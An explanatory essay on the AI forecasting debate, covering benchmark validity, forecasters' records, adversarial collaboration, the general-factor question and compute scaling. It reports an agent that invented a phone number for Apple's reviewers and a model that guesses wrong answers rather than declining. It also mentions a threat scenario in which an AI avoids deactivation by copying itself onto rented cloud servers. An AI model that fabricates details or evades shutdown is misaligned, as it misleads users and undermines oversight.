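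### What a benchmark score measures

The two sides disagreed most clearly about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers want to measure. A written exam on traffic law may show whether someone knows the rules but is a poor test of whether they can park. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI benchmarks have poor construct validity. They think a system could fix the software faults in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, better than any human and still be unable to replace software engineers. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller. It treats some benchmarks, such as the research engineering tasks in RE-Bench, as important evidence about how soon AI could automate AI research.

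A test with poor construct validity is weaker evidence because systems that lack the ability it is meant to measure are still likely to score high. If a capable system would pass 95% of the time and an incapable one 80% of the time, a pass should raise the probability that a system is capable from 50% to only 54%.

An incapable system can score well on a benchmark because benchmarks need precise tasks that a computer can grade, and developers can train a model on such tasks. Sometimes the model has also seen the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by researchers, cites an experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When the experimenters hid one answer option, GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its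 training data.

Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. An agent may fail a shopping task because a CAPTCHA blocks it, and a benchmark with hundreds of tasks leaves little money to spend on each. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing benchmarks with a few long tasks in the real world, where people may step in when something incidental blocks the agent. In their first test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. It forgot where the right login details were and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A coding benchmark would have missed both errors and the agent's success at everything besides coding, though each real-world test is a sample of one.

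### Forecasters' track records

A forecaster's past accuracy is evidence about how far to trust their other forecasts, and it can be weighed with the same arithmetic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions in 2022. Experts had given AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should therefore have favored the experts by nearly 4 to 1 after that result. Across four AI questions, including this one, experts had given what happened an average chance of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

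The tournament's climate questions complicate this result. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so they were more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate about climate technology, where it was slow. Their better record on AI may partly reflect optimism about their own field rather than insight. Over the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

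More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the median was too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was 88% and the actual score was 81%.

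Even specialists' forecasts can become outdated quickly. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, forecast AI's time horizon at the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and her median forecast was 24. In February, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. But the new measurement was uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few long tasks and the model could do most of them at least sometimes. As models complete more of a test's tasks, the test becomes less useful for measuring how wrong a forecast was.

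Catastrophists cite Kokotajlo's forecasting record more proudly than any other. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario of the following five years. Narayanan and Kapoor called its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" in *AI as Normal Technology*. Praise from opponents is stronger evidence than praise from allies, but people might have forgotten the scenario if it had failed, and nobody has counted how many comparable scenarios failed.

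Narayanan and Kapoor added that Kokotajlo's predictions about social effects were wrong overall even about the direction of change, and he conceded this. For example, he has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared, and he explained in the newsletter Second Thoughts that he was referring to the 2021 scenario. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts show a similar weakness. In August 2026 the team said their biggest error was about how much ordinary people care about AI (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). A survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. Their scenario also had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened as far as they could tell.

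A good record of forecasting capabilities doesn't carry over to forecasting social effects. Capabilities depend heavily on a few inputs that companies increase fairly steadily, such as computing power, so extending a trend often works. Social effects depend on how millions of people and institutions respond, including to the forecasts themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor note that attachment to AI companions surprised most observers, while the widespread AI election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The difficulty of predicting social effects weakens the normalists' forecasts too, since how slowly AI spreads is itself a social effect.

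### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

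At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Argument did not account for all of this small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public began giving the risk after GPT-4's release.

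The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. Many found questions that would shift their own estimates. For example, a concerned participant at 25% might see a one-in-five chance of an answer that would lower their estimate to about 6%, while any other answer would raise it to about 30%. But one of the best questions for bringing the sides together, whether evaluators would find that AI could survive and act on its own, would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Even this question was ambiguous, because one criterion was that AI could avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. That might only require an AI to rent computers from several cloud companies and copy itself onto them, or it might require breaking into guarded data centers, which is much harder.

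The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity, including through a large fall in population or well-being, and concerned participants gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about whether AI would soon become far more capable than people, a premise that catastrophists and accelerationists share. The study compared people who tend to accept that premise with people who tend to reject it, and did not compare catastrophists with accelerationists.

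The result does not prove that good near-term tests are impossible. The sample was small, staff at the study's funder helped find the concerned participants, and everyone chose questions before AI agents were very useful. But the 2025 workshop failed in the same way with different people. Rosenberg (2025) later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about the limits of the method.

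Adversarial collaborations in other fields have also had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and about 41% said it was complicated. The sides may also settle on a test that neither cares about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of one such project on theories of consciousness, warns that searching for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to peripheral ones.

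The Asterisk authors said they were developing measurements that could distinguish their two futures early. CRUX, the project behind both the iPhone app and the rejected research papers, is the closest effort so far. Narayanan and Kapoor help lead it, and its 17 founding members hold a range of views, though none of them wrote *AI 2027*. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), members recorded their predictions before the agents began work on the papers, so readers can check whose were closer.

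### Moving the goalposts

People move the goalposts when they change what counts as success after seeing the result. Skeptics do it when they name a task that AI will never manage and then, once AI manages it, say that the task never required intelligence. Believers do it when a predicted date passes and they say that the date was never important. Both replace the probability they would have given the result beforehand with one that better suits their view, which makes even a strong test worthless.

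Some changes to tests and forecasts are legitimate. A complaint about construct validity is fair if someone makes it before AI passes the test, as Narayanan and Kapoor did with current benchmarks. Bayes' rule requires forecasters to update their dates in response to evidence. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had expected slower progress than the *AI 2027* team, noted that the team's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. Those changes would be a problem only if the team denied its earlier views, which it publishes.

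Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if it improves rapidly. This is consistent, but it means that most news about capabilities can't count against their view, so other evidence must be able to refute it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

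The forecasting prediction has held so far. *AI forecasting in 2026* found professional forecasters still ahead of individual AI systems. It treated papers that claimed otherwise as unreliable because they had tested AI on past events whose outcomes could leak into the test. But the median superforecaster on an expert panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It would be better to settle now whether the benchmark is a fair substitute for teams forecasting elections, because people will argue about it if AI wins.

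The AI Futures Project's grading of its *AI 2027* scenario shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on choices made after the forecast. In February 2026 the project estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For time horizons alone, the pace was 66% of a curve it had originally published, but 104% of the curve its model should have produced, because the published graph contained an error. The project reported both numbers. In August it raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, but by then it had dropped predictions due in 2025, including one for SWE-bench, where progress had been surprisingly slow.

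An average can also hide the most important miss. A participant in a discussion on Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate at the time of the 65% figure, AI was speeding up AI research only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted. That measurement relates most closely to the premise that AI speeds up its own development, but the average combined it with others, such as data center construction.

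## Is intelligence one general ability?

Both camps' arguments start from the premise that intelligence is mostly one general ability. The word "general" covers three different claims:

- Scores rise together. A model that beats others on one kind of task usually beats them on other kinds too.
- Skill transfers. A model that learns one kind of task gets better at others that nobody trained it on.
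- There is one quantity, intelligence, that developers can raise far above the human level.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, pupils at a rich school may beat pupils at a poor one in both French and swimming because their school can pay for good teachers in both, even though learning French doesn't improve their swimming.

### Whether scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one cognitive test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, which he called *g*, explained the pattern. Researchers now apply his method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Suppose three models have these scores:

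| | Chemistry | Coding | Housework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 2% |
| Model B | 70% | 50% | 3% |
| Model C | 80% | 60% | 4% |

To make scores on different tests comparable, a researcher subtracts the test's average from each score and divides by the test's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Model A then scores −1 on every test, B scores 0 and C scores 1. Next, the researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which here is always 1, the highest possible value. Finally, the researcher finds the first principal component, the weighted sum of the adjusted scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. Here it captures all the variation, so one number per model is enough to give its adjusted score on every test.

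Real scores come close to this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in the adjusted scores. For tests given to people, the share is typically 40 to 60%.

Part of the reason is that newer models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%. The share also seemed to fall as companies released reasoning models. It was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 and 64% among four later ones, but four models are too few to support a conclusion.

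Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a larger test and fixed the hypotheses before analyzing the data. It covered 96 configurations of recent models (each a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. All the correlations between benchmarks were positive, and the first component captured 79% of the variation. Zhu also used factor analysis, which separates what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, or 59.6% after an adjustment for release date. The size of that drop is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with no drop.

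Zhu then tried to predict each work benchmark from a model's other scores. The plain average of those scores explained 77% of the variation, and a summary with three factors explained 81%. A single number therefore explains most of the variation, though the extra factors help somewhat. The three-factor summary's advantage disappeared when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fit these data less well.

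*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which one factor explained 66%, and another that found three factors among 29 models. The number of factors found depends partly on the tests and on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that a factor study should use tests that cover most aspects of intelligence, and that psychologists needed decades to assemble such tests for people.

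The method subtracts each test's average at the start, so it cannot detect a weakness that all models share. The three models in the table are nearly useless at housework, yet one factor explains their scores perfectly. A strong common factor is therefore good evidence that scores rise together, but it does not show that AI is about equally good at everything.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

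The best-known attempt to measure AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI combines them using item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. A plain average would not work because old models were never run on the new tests and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones.

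As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model gets a capability, *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the spacing between points still depends on modeling assumptions, as it does for IQ (*General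 capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this comparison).

The index assumes that one number describes each model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the predicted scores match the real ones very well, which they would not if the assumption were badly wrong.

Even so, indexes can rank the best models differently. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, with 169 points. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 61, the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and below Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 66. This can happen even if one factor explains most of the variation. The factor easily separates weak models from strong ones, but the leaders are so close together that the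 choice of benchmarks can decide their order.

### Whether skill transfers

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would be similar. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. A company with more money then gets better results across the board, as a rich school does in every subject.

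Krakauer adds two other possible causes. Companies train their models on overlapping text from the internet, and they optimize for benchmarks they know about. The neuropsychological study also warned that many popular benchmarks may measure the same thing. A common factor would probably appear whether or not abilities transfer, so it is weak evidence for transfer.

The history of AI includes both narrow and more general systems. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary text and then beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

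In Epoch AI's larger and more varied set of benchmarks, the general component captured about half the variation. A weaker second component was high for models that did well at agentic tasks and badly at vision and very hard mathematics. Nearly all of these were Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and advanced mathematics had not improved to match, which is slight evidence for the contingent world. Williams noted that a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the weakness does not seem to have lasted. However, we cannot tell from the proof whether Anthropic removed the weakness with more mathematical training or by improving the model in general.

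François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. As Krakauer summarizes his view, a developer can make a model skilled by training it on enough data, without giving it any general ability to reason. Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A test of that ability has to use tasks the model has not practiced.

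ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, puts an AI into small turn-based games without instructions. The AI has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. For each level, it used the median number of actions among players who finished as a baseline, to measure how efficiently an AI learns as well as whether it succeeds.

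Frontier models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100%, according to scores relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

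The two setups differ in what the model can remember. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses older material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the standard setup (figure from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI argues that a benchmark always tests the surrounding software as well as the model. ARC Prize replies that an AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard setup, which also treats every company alike.

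Much of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from problems with memory rather than with understanding the games. This is still a limitation, since many jobs require deciding what to write down. But someone who saw only the standard score would underestimate how well the model can learn an unfamiliar game.

The rapid rise is better evidence of transfer than a common factor is, because the scored games were unfamiliar. It is not conclusive, since a developer could have trained a model on similar games. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his forecast of AGI earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed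 out that he gave no definition or test. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but expected many problems on open-ended tasks.

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, but Astra used about 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on the adapted setup. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had predicted progress of this kind. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* notes that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, while self-driving cars took decades to develop, but argues that nothing prevents AI from learning as efficiently as people or more so. Astra's result supports that argument on one narrow test, which counts only moves within a game and leaves out the enormous amount of training that came before.

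### Where ability remains uneven

A single scale works worst when it has to include people as well as AI models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds human groups to Epoch AI's framework. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single index can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

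The researchers therefore estimated four separate abilities for each model and human group. As of late August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, they estimated that the leading models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They also estimated that the models were about level with skilled generalists on long agentic tasks and behind experts on abstract puzzles. The lead in science partly reflects how much models remember. On one set of chemistry questions, human specialists scored 43% and the best model 81%, but answering such questions differs from doing research. The estimates are also fragile. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test and test-taker, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently.

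AI systems tend to share the same weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that their capability profiles had similar shapes but different overall levels. Their strengths included language and factual memory, and their weaknesses included planning actions and keeping track of objects. The invented table above shows the same pattern, with one factor explaining the differences among models but not the weaknesses they share. Physical tasks also remain a major weakness. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a Stanford HAI figure in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

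The leading models also differ greatly in how often they guess. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on 59% of the factual questions it failed to answer correctly. In October it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Astra ranked second on the firm's overall index, so high general capability does not guarantee that a model will decline when it lacks the answer. Guessing may be a tendency learned in training rather than a lack of ability, since a model might be able to detect its own uncertainty and still answer.

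*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) gives a reason to treat reliability as partly separate from other abilities. It analyzed models' answers to individual questions and found that resistance to common misconceptions formed a different factor from quantitative reasoning, although the researchers chose to keep three factors. Mowshowitz described a similar mismatch in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he said had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He wrote that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted.

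### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

The psychologist Steven Pinker called superintelligence incoherent in a 2023 interview that *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* quotes. He compared it to the idea of a "general machine". Real intelligence, he said, is a set of algorithms for solving particular kinds of problems, so there will probably always be devices that exceed people at some challenges and not at others. He was still disputing forecasts of extinction by superintelligence in November 2026, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

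Pinker may be right about how intelligence works but wrong that superintelligence is incoherent. A system could beat the best people at nearly every cognitive task, and be superintelligent in that sense, without having a single underlying ability. It could use thousands of separate algorithms, much as a hospital relies on different doctors to treat different diseases.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is poorly defined, especially across species, and that nobody can measure it on a one-dimensional scale. They would rather ask how much power a technology gives people to change their environment.

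The AI Futures Project answers with a joke paper from 2017 that uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human, because size has no single definition. A snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is longer than a person but much narrower. Yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. In the same way, they write, it may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. They expect some future AI to be so far ahead of people that the definition of intelligence will no longer matter.

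This answers the charge of incoherence well, but it doesn't establish that intelligence is one quantity. A jumbo jet is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so we can say it is larger without combining those measurements. Current AI is more like the snake, far ahead of people in some abilities and behind in others. The comparison shows that we could recognize a superintelligence if someone built one, but not how hard it would be to build. If there is one general ability, a developer who keeps raising it will eventually have an AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, including fields the developer never worked on, but if there are many abilities, the developer will have to raise each one past the human level.

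The two sides also disagree about how far AI can exceed that level. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but they think it will do so in relatively few real-world tasks. They believe, for example, that trained people already forecast elections nearly as well as possible, and that chance causes most of the remaining error.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to fall at the level people have reached. Evolution did not select people for accurate forecasts. The best forecasters have also improved since the 1980s, as researchers identified unusually skilled individuals and learned to combine their predictions. These improvements show that earlier experts had not reached the limit, but they don't show how far away it is now. The project concedes that forecasting may have little room left to improve. The room for improvement probably differs from task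 to task, so a system could be vastly superhuman at mathematics and only slightly better than people at predicting elections.

### Telling general ability from patchy ability

The alternative to one general ability is not narrow AI of the old kind, since current models already do many different things. It is AI whose abilities are wide but patchy, because developers have trained it separately for each field. Several observations would help to tell the two apart:

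| Observation | If ability is general | If it is wide but patchy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a model heavily in one field and leave out another | Scores rise in both | Scores rise mainly in the first |
| Models take tests of unusual tasks that nobody trained them on | Stronger models do better, in the usual order | The usual ranking predicts scores poorly |
| Developers neglect a known weakness for several model generations | It shrinks anyway | It mostly remains |
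| Companies with different priorities release models at about the same time | The same models lead nearly everywhere | Each leads where its developer invested |

The training experiment would be the most direct test, because it changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Companies could run it on their strongest models, but outsiders would need to see the training data to check the result. Comparing models released at about the same time costs less and removes the effect of release date, but differences in budget could still create a common factor.

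Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks but explains why this is difficult. Outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract the most attention, which makes AI abilities look more uneven than they are. Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing tasks before trying them on any model and publishing all the results. A model's first score on such a test would matter most, because later scores may reflect practice.

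Even in the contingent world, AI could keep improving in all areas. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to how many skills developers can train into a model, but each improvement would need its own data and computing power. Broad progress would continue only while companies could afford it.

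## Will scaling continue to pay?

The premise that scaling keeps raising AI's ability combines two claims. The first is that companies will find several times more computing power every year, along with the data to use it on. The second is that each increase will produce more useful ability. Either claim could be false while the other is true. Companies might run short of electricity while larger models were still improving rapidly, or they might build enormous data centers and find that the resulting models were hardly better than the old ones.

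### The scaling laws

The case for continuing returns from scaling began with a measurement of how well models predict text. During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text, or token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 10% has a loss of 2.3. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that the model has not seen.

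In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's average loss falls smoothly as computing power rises, as long as developers also enlarge the model and its training text. Loss was roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computation used in training. Ten times the computation therefore cuts loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation.

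Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that developers had been making models too large and giving them too little text. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but less text and used about the same computation. The best policy, they found, was to increase parameters and text in equal proportion, so 100 times the computation calls for about ten times as much of each. They fitted the loss with the formula

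*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and both exponents are close to 0.3. The constant *E*, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict exactly how a sentence will continue. Scaling can shrink only the rest, so the simple power law cannot hold forever.

Spending ten times as much to cut loss by only 11% can be worthwhile, partly because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. The answer to a hard problem in a physics textbook may take up three tokens in a chapter of 10,000, so a model that learns to solve the problem barely lowers its average loss.

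Long tasks also magnify small improvements. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds on 37% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds on 90%. If each step were a single token, the loss per step would fall from 0.010 to 0.001. The same drop in the average loss across all text, which is typically about 2, would be a reduction of less than half a percent.

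The scaling laws are strong evidence that larger models will predict text better, but only indirect evidence that they will do more useful work, because the next fall in loss may not come from skills people want. A model can also improve its predictions by memorizing rare surnames.

### Three ways to spend computing power

The newsletter Transformer recalled that headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead because companies were reportedly getting too little from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this when it disappointed many people in February 2025. By then, developers had started to use more computing power for reinforcement learning and for inference, which is the computation a model does each time someone uses it, including any reasoning before it answers. A developer pays for pretraining and reinforcement learning once per model, but inference costs money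 at every use.

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the most detailed case that these newer kinds of scaling are expensive. His October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published showing how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's chart for its next reasoning model, o3, showed a similar slope.

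Ord then compared inference and reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggested that getting the same improvement through inference takes about 1,000 times more compute. Reinforcement learning seems to need twice as many tenfold increases as inference, six rather than three, so the same improvement would take about a million times more compute.

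Scaling up reinforcement learning nevertheless added little to the total computation used in training at first, because developers had been doing so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025, and Ord thought that the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase that would add little to the total. After that, companies would mostly have to improve results by using more computation each time a model answers, and he suggested that they may have lost the ability to turn more computing power into greater intelligence.

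Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepted much of this but disputed how long the costs last. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath problems. By December a newer model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. The price of reaching a given level of ability seemed to fall by a factor of five to ten each year. At the tenfold rate, a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautioned that smaller, cheaper models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work, so the true fall may be slower.

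The reply also questioned the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts had only a few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. In another experiment, which used much less computation, a different training method had more than doubled the slope. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost.

Later data count against Ord's more pessimistic conclusion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, shows the best score on its capabilities index rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. The index doesn't show which kind of scaling produced the gains, but larger models are one candidate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in spring 2026 with striking hacking skills. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd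 noted that it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times larger. He thought the model might reflect an unusually large increase in training that Anthropic could not repeat at the same pace.

Ord's point about the cost of use looks stronger. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough and based on reports from companies such as Google. If it is about right, people who want the strongest models will pay more for them and everyone else will move to smaller ones. Today's best abilities should still become cheap within a few years.

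### How fast the inputs are growing

In August 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be possible by 2030. Epoch AI expected electric power to run short first, followed by chips. It also considered whether scaling would be limited by data or by delays in passing information among huge numbers of chips.

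The trend has kept up so far. The largest training run with a public estimate, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Another 400-fold increase would reach the 2030 figure, and at five times a year that takes less than four years. Companies now disclose little about their training runs, however, so the recent part of the trend is uncertain. Epoch AI's rates for the main inputs are:

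| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation in the largest language-model training runs | 5× |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5× |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× |

Training runs have grown twice as fast as chip sales, which cannot go on indefinitely. About a third of the growth has come from training for longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because the chips and methods go out of date, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. Any further growth would then have to come from more or better chips.

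### Power and the November votes

According to The Decoder, the 2024 study projected that by 2030 a single site would have 1 to 5 gigawatts available, and a training run spread over many sites would have 2 to 45. A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes. The largest AI data centers are now close to one gigawatt, and developers have begun work on much larger ones. OpenAI's total across all its sites rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

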